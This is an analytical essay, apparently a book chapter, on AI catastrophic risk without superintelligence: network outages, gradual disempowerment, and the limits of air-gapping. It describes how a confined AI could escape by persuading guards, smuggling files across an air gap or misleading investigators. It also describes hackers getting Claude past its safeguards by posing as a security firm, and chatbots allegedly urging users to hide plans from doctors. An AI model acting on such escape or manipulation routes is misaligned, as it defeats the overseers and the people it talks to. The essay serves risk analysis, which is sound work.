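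The aviation failure was the most serious. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights, and the Federal Aviation Administration lost stable communications or radar at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports. The new router set off around 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds.

On the Monday evening, Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, discussed the failures on Fox News. He said that someone in the technology industry, whom he would not name, had told him, "I believe that it's the SI". Vasile (2026) explains in *Mullin: Wave of Tech Failures May Be Linked to AI* that the Trump administration uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", in place of "AI". The term makes an ordinary coding tool sound like the machine in Bostrom's book. A viewer who didn't know this could easily have thought that a cabinet member had blamed a superintelligence for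 the failures.

Mullin went on to describe something much less dramatic. His contact theorized that programs able to write and repair their own code make changes faster than older systems can cope with. Mullin compared this to altering one part of a house and then having to change everything else. He was 98% certain that the failures were not a cyberattack and called them "all individually unrelated". He offered no technical evidence for the theory and didn't name any program that might have been involved.

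Fortune magazine nevertheless ran a headline about bank accounts and airline tickets "under attack from rogue AI". Lichtenberg (2026) is more careful in the article itself, which also appears under the title *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*, and points out that Mullin's description sounds more like the companies' explanations than like a rogue superintelligence. Many people read only the headline, and the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that headlines alone can raise fears of catastrophe.

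None of the organisations blamed AI, and Microsoft specifically ruled out AI agents. The FAA had announced three days before the aviation failure that it would extend an AI-supported planning tool to all its centres, so suspicion was understandable, but officials and the tool's developer said it had played no part. Gary Marcus, who usually criticises exaggerated claims about AI, told Lichtenberg that he shared the intuition of Mullin's contact and doubted that the companies were being fully candid. They may not have been, since each had a reputation to protect. But Marcus offered no evidence that AI was involved, and suggested that outside researchers might find some in public logs.

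Four failures in five days can happen by coincidence, even though they look connected. Suppose outages on this scale happen independently at an average rate of two a month, a figure invented for illustration. Four of them would then fall within some five-day period in about one year out of ten, so this would happen several times over a few decades without a common cause. People would notice those weeks far more than the hundreds in which the failures were spread out.

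The inquiries were still under way on 18 November. Investigators did not know why installing one router had overloaded the whole network, and the manufacturer's parent company said the equipment had worked as configured. The FAA was also looking at a radar site in Texas where someone had replaced a router three weeks earlier. Investigators could still find that AI-written code contributed to one of the failures. That would support part of the theory Mullin passed on, but it would not mean that an AI had escaped or had wanted to ground the planes.

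## Harm from connected systems that are not superintelligent

The outages of November 2026 grounded aircraft and held up bank transactions, and by 18 November investigators had found no AI behind them. People who doubt the escape story often point to failures like these. They say that serious harm doesn't require a superintelligence, and they may mean any of three things:

1. Weaker systems already do harm.
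2. Weaker systems could cause a catastrophe.
3. Weaker systems could end human control over the future, or human life.

Each claim is harder to defend than the one before it. The computer scientist Cal Newport, for example, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build a superintelligence but could do harm by trying. That commits him only to the first claim. "Weaker" systems also range from a few pages of code to an AGI.

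### Four cases of damage

Robert Morris meant his worm of November 1988 to spread quietly. Before installing itself, it checked whether a computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he made it install itself one time in seven even when the answer was yes. This was far too often, and copies piled up until the machines slowed to a halt. The usual estimate of 6,000 infected computers, a tenth of the internet, began as a guess. An American appeals court later estimated that dealing with the worm cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time.

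In June 2017, hackers hid a destructive program called NotPetya in an update to M.E.Doc, tax software that many Ukrainian firms used. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. NotPetya took passwords from each computer's memory and used them, along with flaws in Windows, to reach other computers on the same network. It displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no way to restore the files. It spread far beyond Ukraine and hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

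In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty file. The file made CrowdStrike's software try to read a 21st piece of data when there were only 20, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, fewer than 1% of the computers running Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the failure cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion.

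In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. The hackers told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and gave it the job in small pieces that looked harmless. The company said Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only four to six decision points per campaign. Claude also made up login details that didn't work and presented public information as secret. Outside specialists complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its account.

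| Case | What people intended | Part played by intelligence or intent in the machine | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | To spread a program unnoticed | None | A few days for most sites |
| NotPetya, 2017 | To damage Ukraine | None; it followed fixed rules | Maersk rebuilt its network in ten days |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | To protect customers | None in the failure | About 99% of the affected software was running again within ten days |
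| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | To steal secrets | Considerable skill, but the hackers chose the aim | Anthropic closed the accounts over about ten days |

These cases settle the first claim, since three of them required no intelligence in the program. The two that cost billions began with trusted updates that customers' computers installed automatically. In the espionage case, AI let a small team attack many organisations at once, although the team still had to check the AI's work, which was sometimes false.

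### From damage to catastrophe

In *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 essay in Scientific American, Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, notes that Covid-19 killed almost seven million people and that the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki probably killed more than 200,000. None of the four cases comes close to either toll. To support the second claim, a writer has to explain how the damage could grow by several orders of magnitude without a superintelligence to direct it.

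Gary Marcus says in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023) that he is less worried about superintelligence in the near term than about "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use. His argument is roughly that companies release such a system and connect it to other software, which lets it act in the world and deal with people. Criminals and terrorists then use it to produce fraud and propaganda faster and more convincingly than they could alone. Propaganda on that scale might help to start a nuclear war, or a terrorist group might deliberately spread a disease worse than covid.

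For Marcus, the important variable is power, which often depends on access. An idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. The software failures fit this view, since CrowdStrike's file did so much damage because the company's software ran in the most protected part of Windows. So do *Colossus* and *WarGames*, where people give a computer control of the missiles.

The last step is much weaker than the others. Marcus doesn't explain how propaganda would lead to a nuclear launch, and he says nobody has any idea how likely such outcomes are. Unreliability also limits what criminals can do with a mediocre system, as the invented logins in the espionage case show. By June 2023 he was telling AFP that he was not "that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete enough (Jammot, 2023, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*).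 So he accepts the second claim as a real possibility and doubts the third.

The philosopher Michael Huemer also thinks that human misuse is a graver danger than a machine with its own aims. Far fewer of the six claims in the escape story have to be true for misuse to cause harm. The AI needn't have a harmful goal, because a person provides it, and it needn't escape if its owner is willing to run it. On the other hand, police can arrest a person, and very few people want to kill everyone. Most criminals want money, which they can only spend if society survives.

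New technology could make those few more dangerous. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen says he thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would bring and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to create, whether or not any system goes rogue. He says that many people find the rogue machine implausible and then wrongly dismiss the whole danger. His argument supports Huemer's view of where the danger lies, but it assumes a superintelligence. An AI that is merely good at biology might also make some dangerous technologies easier to create, though to a lesser extent.

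### Many small failures that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts the usual "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions caused by AI build up and weaken society's ability to cope, until something sets off an irreversible collapse.

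She borrows her method from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complicated whole affect one another. A fault in one part, such as a bug in a model or a bad trade by a program, spreads to whatever depends on that part, and each new failure makes others worse. For instance, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist it, and governments respond with more surveillance. Eventually the system reaches a threshold and changes abruptly, like glass that shatters under rising pressure.

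Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into botnets that attack power grids, much as Anthropic's researchers fear. Small laboratories use AI to design diseases. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people own more than 70% of the world's wealth. None of these problems would end civilisation on its own. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, markets crash and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, so governments can't organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

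Most of these steps have some precedent, and none requires a superintelligence. But the example doesn't illustrate the theory very well. Kasirzadeh says that a modest disturbance could bring down a society once it is fragile enough, yet the trigger in her story is a simultaneous attack on three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to covid, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. Covid only partly supports her argument, because the same connections also helped scientists share the virus's genetic code and develop vaccines within a year.

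Kasirzadeh's theory depends on whether societies recover completely between shocks. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that every crisis destroys a tenth of a society's capacity to cope. If the society rebuilds all of it before the next crisis, it is no worse off after a hundred crises. If each recovery leaves that capacity 2% lower than it was before the crisis, half of it is gone after 35 crises. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes that the general trend is towards fragility.

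People learn from software failures, but often too slowly to prevent the next one. Within weeks of the Morris worm, the American government funded a permanent team at Carnegie Mellon to coordinate responses to such attacks, which left the internet better defended. In March 2017, Microsoft released a repair for the Windows flaws that NotPetya later exploited. A worm called WannaCry used one of those flaws in May to disrupt British hospitals, yet many companies still hadn't installed the repair when NotPetya struck in June. These cases don't show the steady decline that the theory depends on, and nobody has measured whether AI is causing one.

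### Losing control without an intelligence explosion

Victoria Krakovna, a machine learning researcher who helped found the Future of Life Institute, was an early defender of the third claim. She was tired of hearing that there was nothing to worry about because an intelligence explosion sounded like science fiction. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), she says she would expect general AI to threaten humanity even if she knew such an explosion was impossible.

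She argues first that companies, governments and researchers gain by making AI as powerful as they can, and have no reason to stop at the human level. It is also hard to specify what people want. If someone tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible, without also telling it to obey speed limits and avoid pedestrians, it will drive dangerously. In a real experiment, a program was supposed to design a circuit that produced a regular electrical wave. Instead, it built a crude radio that picked up the wave from nearby computers.

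Even a machine that understood our values might not adopt them. Humans understand that evolution favoured having descendants, but we still eat sugar and use contraception. Krakovna also gives the familiar reasons for a machine to protect itself and gather resources, and predicts that a general AI with internet access could hack thousands of computers and copy itself onto them. She expected researchers to skip containment measures because they are inconvenient, which was a good prediction given how leaky OpenAI's sandboxes turned out to be.

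Krakovna describes AI's intelligence rising over months or years instead of in a sudden jump, which she thinks could still be too fast for governments. But she expects AI to pass the human level in important ways, and she never claims that today's systems, or a permanently mediocre AI, could end human control. Her argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but it may still require a superintelligence, and it doesn't show that weak systems are an existential danger.

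*Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, because nobody in it has to plan a takeover, and the AI systems may do exactly what their owners ask. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. The disempowerment happens in stages:

1. AI systems become cheaper and better than people at more and more kinds of work, including management and decision-making.
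2. Firms and countries that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't, so the others copy them or lose out.
3. Governments, employers and media companies come to depend on AI instead of people, and have less reason to give people what they want.
4. Whoever gains from this uses the money to influence laws and opinion, which makes it harder to reverse.
5. People can no longer command resources or influence decisions, and perhaps cannot secure food and shelter.

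About 60% of American economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. People can get the coffee they want because others pay for their work. If AI does the work, that money no longer goes mainly to workers. If an economy grew tenfold while the share paid in wages fell from 60% to 6%, workers would earn the same total as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of share relative disempowerment. It would feel like prosperity, and in their simple model, wages rise for a while before they collapse.

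Absolute disempowerment comes later, if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a shorter version of this path, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can't afford what they need to survive. It classes the danger as unintentional and spread across many systems. There would be no single machine to switch off, and most remedies would have to come later, through how society uses AI and supports people without work.

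Governments could change in the same way. Those that live on oil revenue often pay less attention to their citizens because they don't need their taxes. Even dictators need soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines would not depend on its people for revenue or enforcement. Culture also depends on people. An ideology that destroyed everyone who believed in it would die out with them, unless AI systems could keep spreading it.

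Kulveit and colleagues think it would help if governments taxed AI and gave everyone an income, but people would then depend on the state for everything, and it would need very little from them. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process, although they believe people can still intervene. They also quote an estimate by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually give up control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction, separate from other AI dangers. That is one person's guess, and it is ten times Carlsmith's original figure for power-seeking AI.

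### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would let society slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he complains that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe such a slide and include only feedback that makes things worse. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

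Jedlička thinks that some of the most serious disruption may come from how people react to AI's expected arrival, and not only from AI itself. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of being replaced could likewise produce strikes, bans and new political parties long before AI could replace most workers. Growing American opposition to local data centres is already a sign of this.

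Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that resistance to automation will fail is the least certain part of their argument. They reason that opponents have to keep winning against companies that grow richer as they automate, and that a country that holds back may lose to one that doesn't. This is plausible where competition is fierce, as in finance or defence, but less plausible for whole societies, which have often accepted lower output for shorter working hours or cleaner air.

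Resistance would be harder if people had forgotten how to manage without AI, which Eisikovits thinks is the real danger. People used to decide for themselves whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch, and they get worse at such judgements as they make fewer of them. Recommendation systems also leave less room for lucky discoveries, and students who let a chatbot write their essays may not learn to think critically. Danaher makes a similar argument in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, without assuming that machines become very intelligent. He fears that automation will turn people from moral agents, who take responsibility for what they do, into moral patients, who mostly have things done to them.

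Eisikovits expects humanity to survive these losses, though in a poorer form. He also called the catastrophic scenarios science fiction, because the AI of 2023 couldn't plan the many smaller goals they involve. That argument is weaker now, since the July 2026 agents planned and carried out a break-in over several days, but his point about judgement doesn't depend on it. Lost skills wouldn't end human control by themselves, but they would make the process Kulveit's group describes much harder to reverse.

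The third claim therefore combines two predictions, that humans could lose control without a superintelligence and that the machines would kill everyone. The first is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues assume machines that compete with people in almost every role, which means something close to AGI. They offer much less support for the second. They suggest that people might become unable to feed themselves, but hungry people with votes, weapons or farmland would resist before that happened.

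### Recovery from a failure and from an opponent

People who fear superintelligence can accept most of this and still think it misses their point. Yudkowsky and Soares are less concerned with misuse by people than with stopping "an indifferent optimizer from razing the world", in the words of Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critical article about their book. They want governments to forbid anyone to own more than eight advanced AI chips without oversight, which would not prevent another faulty update.

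Their side can point out that the known disasters are small. NotPetya cost about $10 billion, roughly what the world economy produced in an hour in 2017. A hundred NotPetyas would bring the damage to $1 trillion, the level in Carlsmith's fourth premise, but would still fall far short of an existential threat, which Torres defines as one that could cause human extinction or the irreversible decline of civilisation.

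People who fear superintelligence in particular can also point to the recoveries from these failures. CrowdStrike's file did not change when engineers began to remove it, and NotPetya did not adapt when Maersk started to rebuild, so people had time to work out what had happened. A superintelligence would expect repairs and could corrupt the backups first, mislead investigators and attack again wherever the repairs were succeeding. On this view, people have had a chance to recover from every other disaster, and only an opponent that plans better than they do can prevent that.

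This is a good argument about extinction, because it explains why a long list of expensive accidents is little evidence about the worst case and why more accidents of the same sort needn't lead to it. But it assumes that people can count on recovering unless somebody outwits them. Maersk recovered from NotPetya partly by luck, even though the program was not acting to prevent its recovery. NotPetya wiped nearly all of the servers that mapped Maersk's network and its users. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken that server offline before the attack.

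A system can also adapt without being superintelligent. Human hackers adapt every day, and so did the Toronto researchers' experimental worm and OpenAI's agents. Defenders can still beat such opponents, but they can't assume that the failure will stay the same while they respond to it.

People can't undo a nuclear war or bring back the victims of a pandemic, even if nobody is trying to prevent a recovery. Gradual disempowerment takes away people's ability to use a second chance. The CrowdStrike failure was obvious, and thousands of technicians knew how to fix it. A country that had slowly handed its economy and government to AI might never see an obvious failure, and might have few people left who could run things without AI. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that these people would still be alive and might yet change course. That answers claims about extinction, but people who have lost the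 means to act on what they want would struggle to change course.

The two sides also disagree about which dangers to work on. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that talk of a rogue superintelligence may distract regulators from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse, and that work on these would also reduce the longer-term danger. Tested backups, fewer automatic permissions and staff who can work by hand would limit the damage from a bad update, a criminal or an AI worm. They would also help, though much less, against a system that could plan around them, and would hardly help at all if voters and companies chose to hand over control. Marcus refuses to rank the dangers, and points out that doctors treat sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer.

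## Harm from systems with no internet connection

NotPetya and the faulty CrowdStrike update reached their victims through networks. Disconnecting a dangerous system would close that route but would not remove the danger entirely. A computer with no connection can still control a machine in the same room, and people can still read its output, act on it and carry files to other computers. Some of the evidence for this comes from systems that worked offline. The rest comes from online chatbots and shows only that an AI can contribute to harm through conversation, which needs no network.

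### Controlling a machine directly

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Its maker, the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven in American and Canadian clinics. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, killing some and seriously injuring others. Leveson and Turner (1993) traced the causes in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

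AECL's earlier machines also had computers, but mainly for convenience. Separate circuits and mechanical locks kept the beam safe whatever the software did. For the Therac-25, AECL left out some of these protections and relied on a program that one person had written over several years. The program let several tasks read and change the same data at once, so a difference in timing could produce a dangerous result. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator quickly corrected a typing mistake, and the machine was left partly set for the wrong treatment.

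An older model, the Therac-20, had related software faults but injured nobody, because its locks still worked. Neither machine's program had any intelligence.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justification. When the first injured patient told the technician "You burned me", the technician replied that this was impossible. AECL later said the same to clinics in Washington State and Texas, and wrongly told them that there had been no other accidents. The Tyler clinic put its machine back into service on 7 April 1986, and four days later the machine overdosed a second patient. Leveson and Turner recount that staff at Yakima, in Washington State, kept treating a woman after her skin had reddened in a striped pattern, and that nobody acknowledged the malfunction until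 after later accidents.

In February 1987, 20 months after the first overdose, American and Canadian regulators had AECL tell its customers to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. AECL added hardware safeguards, but the general lesson, that safety should not depend on software alone, has not lasted well. Leveson writes in *The Therac-25*, a later review of the accidents, that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls those too.

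Israel's Harpy drone, a weapon in service since the 1990s, circles over an area its operators have chosen, selects an enemy radar it detects there, and dives into it. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that fighters in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed anyone by itself, and the manufacturer said that an operator must approve each attack.

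Armies have a practical reason to want weapons that work without a connection, since an enemy can jam a drone's radio link but not a program running inside the drone. A drone that has lost its link also can't receive an order to stop, which makes it harder to control, although it will stop when its fuel runs out.

### Influencing the people who talk to it

An AI that controls no machinery can still try to persuade its guards to release it, as the confined machines in Barrat's and Bostrom's books do. Yudkowsky played such an AI in two private text chats in 2002, and both times the person playing the guard let him out, even though they would have earned $10 or $20 by refusing. He kept the transcripts secret, so nobody else can check what persuaded the guards or whether it would work on other people. He reports in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he lost two of three later games.

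There is now much better evidence about real AI systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

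| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points, compared with the neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after two coaching sessions | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About the same as the coached debaters |
| AI without limits | About 13 |

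The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. They were also coached by practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, but this coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers limited it. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could rarely tell them apart.

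This suggests that limiting how much and how fast a confined system can write would be a simple precaution. The AI would still argue about as well as a coached champion, but no better. Slow hardware would have a similar effect. Anthropic's 15 television boxes produced 18 words a minute, so a 294-word message would take about 16 minutes, though a good computer would be much faster.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser. So AI can influence what people do as well as what they say they believe, at least when little is at stake.

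Most of this influence faded. When Hackenburg's team asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the AI's effect on giving was no longer detectable. Repeated conversations could have a more lasting effect, and a guard might talk to a confined AI every day. But changing a volunteer's view of a policy is much easier than getting a trained guard to break a rule that they know is there to protect them.

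### What families allege in court

Recent lawsuits allege far more serious effects on people who were not guarding an AI. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had validated his most harmful thoughts. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied the allegations and attributed any harm at least partly to misuse of its product. Three more suits followed in October 2026. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that one concerns the suicide of a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. In the other two, users allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT led to psychosis.

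Other families blame ChatGPT's medical advice for a relative's death. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) describes a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose. His parents say ChatGPT at first refused to advise him about drugs but began to do so after OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI replied that this version is no longer available and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. In October 2026, the parents of a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy also sued. They say GPT-4o helped her plan to stop taking her medication and urged her not to tell her doctors about the plan. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* notes that the allegations are unproven and that OpenAI had not yet answered them in court.

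These are the families' accounts, and a court still has to decide whether the deaths would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. Some of them would die soon after a conversation whatever the chatbot had written, so the number of lawsuits doesn't measure how often chatbots contribute to a death, and the records of individual conversations are better evidence.

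Some suits concern harm to other people. One man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him, although prosecutors had dropped the case against her for insufficient evidence. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University also sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot failed to recognise the threat in the accused gunman's messages.

In all of these cases, the user reached a model on OpenAI's servers over the internet. But if the allegations are true, the text caused the harm, and someone could have a similar conversation with an open-weight model on a computer with no connection. The lawsuits mostly describe a chatbot that was too agreeable. They do not allege that it had a plan of its own or was cleverer than its users.

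### Crossing an air gap

People who work behind an air gap still need to move data, and a program can travel with it. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Iran kept the computers that controlled the centrifuges off the internet, but the worm apparently got in on a USB stick. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged making it.

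Stuxnet's makers could not guide it over the internet once it was inside the plant, so they had to build in all the information it needed about its target. They had probably been working on it since at least 2005. Stuxnet did physical damage offline without any intelligence of its own, but this took years of human planning and detailed knowledge of one particular plant.

In 2008 someone plugged an infected USB stick into a laptop at an American military command, and the program on it spread to both classified and unclassified systems. The Pentagon took nearly 14 months to clean them.

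In both cases, people outside had written a program to get in, whereas an AI behind an air gap would need someone to carry something out. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is far more than Stuxnet's half a megabyte or so but still fits on a cheap memory stick. It would be harder to find a person with a reason to carry the file and a suitable computer on which somebody would run it. The AI might instead hide a much smaller program inside something useful, as Barrat's Busy Child considers doing.

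An air gap becomes less effective the more often people carry files across it. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand of these files contains something harmful. If staff carry one file a week, the chance of at least one harmful file in a year is about 5%. If they carry 20 every working day, it is over 99%. Checking each file would lower the risk, but people can only check for tricks they know about.

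### Teaching someone a dangerous skill

An AI might also do harm by teaching a user to do something dangerous. Biology is the usual example, because a disease spreads between people without computers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM assistance improved the performance of 153 people with little laboratory experience.

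Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and the virus they tried to make was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen such conversations.

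Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Perhaps people learn to handle cells and instruments more easily from a video than from written advice.

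The result is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with this few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The group with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

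The trial does not show how much later models would help. Models have improved since then, and users may get more out of them with practice. For example, two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But they gave everyone an equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. A new trial with current models and more practised users would show whether the gap between knowing how to do the work and being able to do it has narrowed.

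Both groups had internet access, so the trial doesn't show how much an offline model would help someone with no other source of information. Such people are probably rare. An attacker who is already online would mainly want a model on their own computer for privacy. A company can block an account or report a suspicious conversation, but it can't see what someone asks an open-weight model on a disconnected machine.

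### How far isolation helps

Disconnecting a system from the internet mostly confines its harm to one place. Therac-25 radiation therapy machines injured or killed six patients in 19 months, while an update that CrowdStrike sent over the internet crashed millions of computers within 78 minutes. Isolation also limits persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even an extremely persuasive AI has to reach its audience, and an isolated one can reach only the people who come to it and anyone they repeat its words to.

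Isolation also prevents most of what makes an escaped AI frightening. The system can't rent a server, steal money from a bank account, build a botnet or copy itself to another country. If its operators become suspicious, they can switch off the only copy. An AI trying to avoid shutdown would first have to persuade somebody with access to help it.

An off switch is useful only if people know they need to use it. Anyone at a clinic could have switched off a Therac-25, but for months AECL assured clinics it could not overdose a patient. An AI that gave bad advice persuasively could likewise stay in use for a long time. If it gave mostly excellent advice, as the hostile AI in *Stuxnet, not Skynet* does, its owners might not want to switch it off.

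Disconnecting a system from the internet also makes it harder for people to monitor and repair. OpenAI was able to remove GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, as IBTimes UK reports, because it controlled the servers. If millions of people had been running the model on disconnected computers, each would have had to delete their own copy. A large number of isolated copies may therefore be harder to control than an online service, although a single isolated copy is easier.

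Isolation greatly reduces the chance that an AI will spread beyond control, as long as few files move between the isolated computer and others, and somebody checks them. It protects much less against a user who wants to misuse the AI's answers or who trusts bad ones. It doesn't protect at all against a fault in a machine that the computer already controls, where a mechanical lock like the Therac-20's protects better.

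Isolation is least certain to work against a superintelligence, which could gain power through its owners or keepers, as Tegmark's Prometheus does. Limiting it to short, slow messages and having several independent guards would make manipulation harder, but nobody can test how well these restrictions would work against a mind far better than any human's. They would also make the system less useful, so a company that had spent billions of dollars building it would have a strong reason to relax them.
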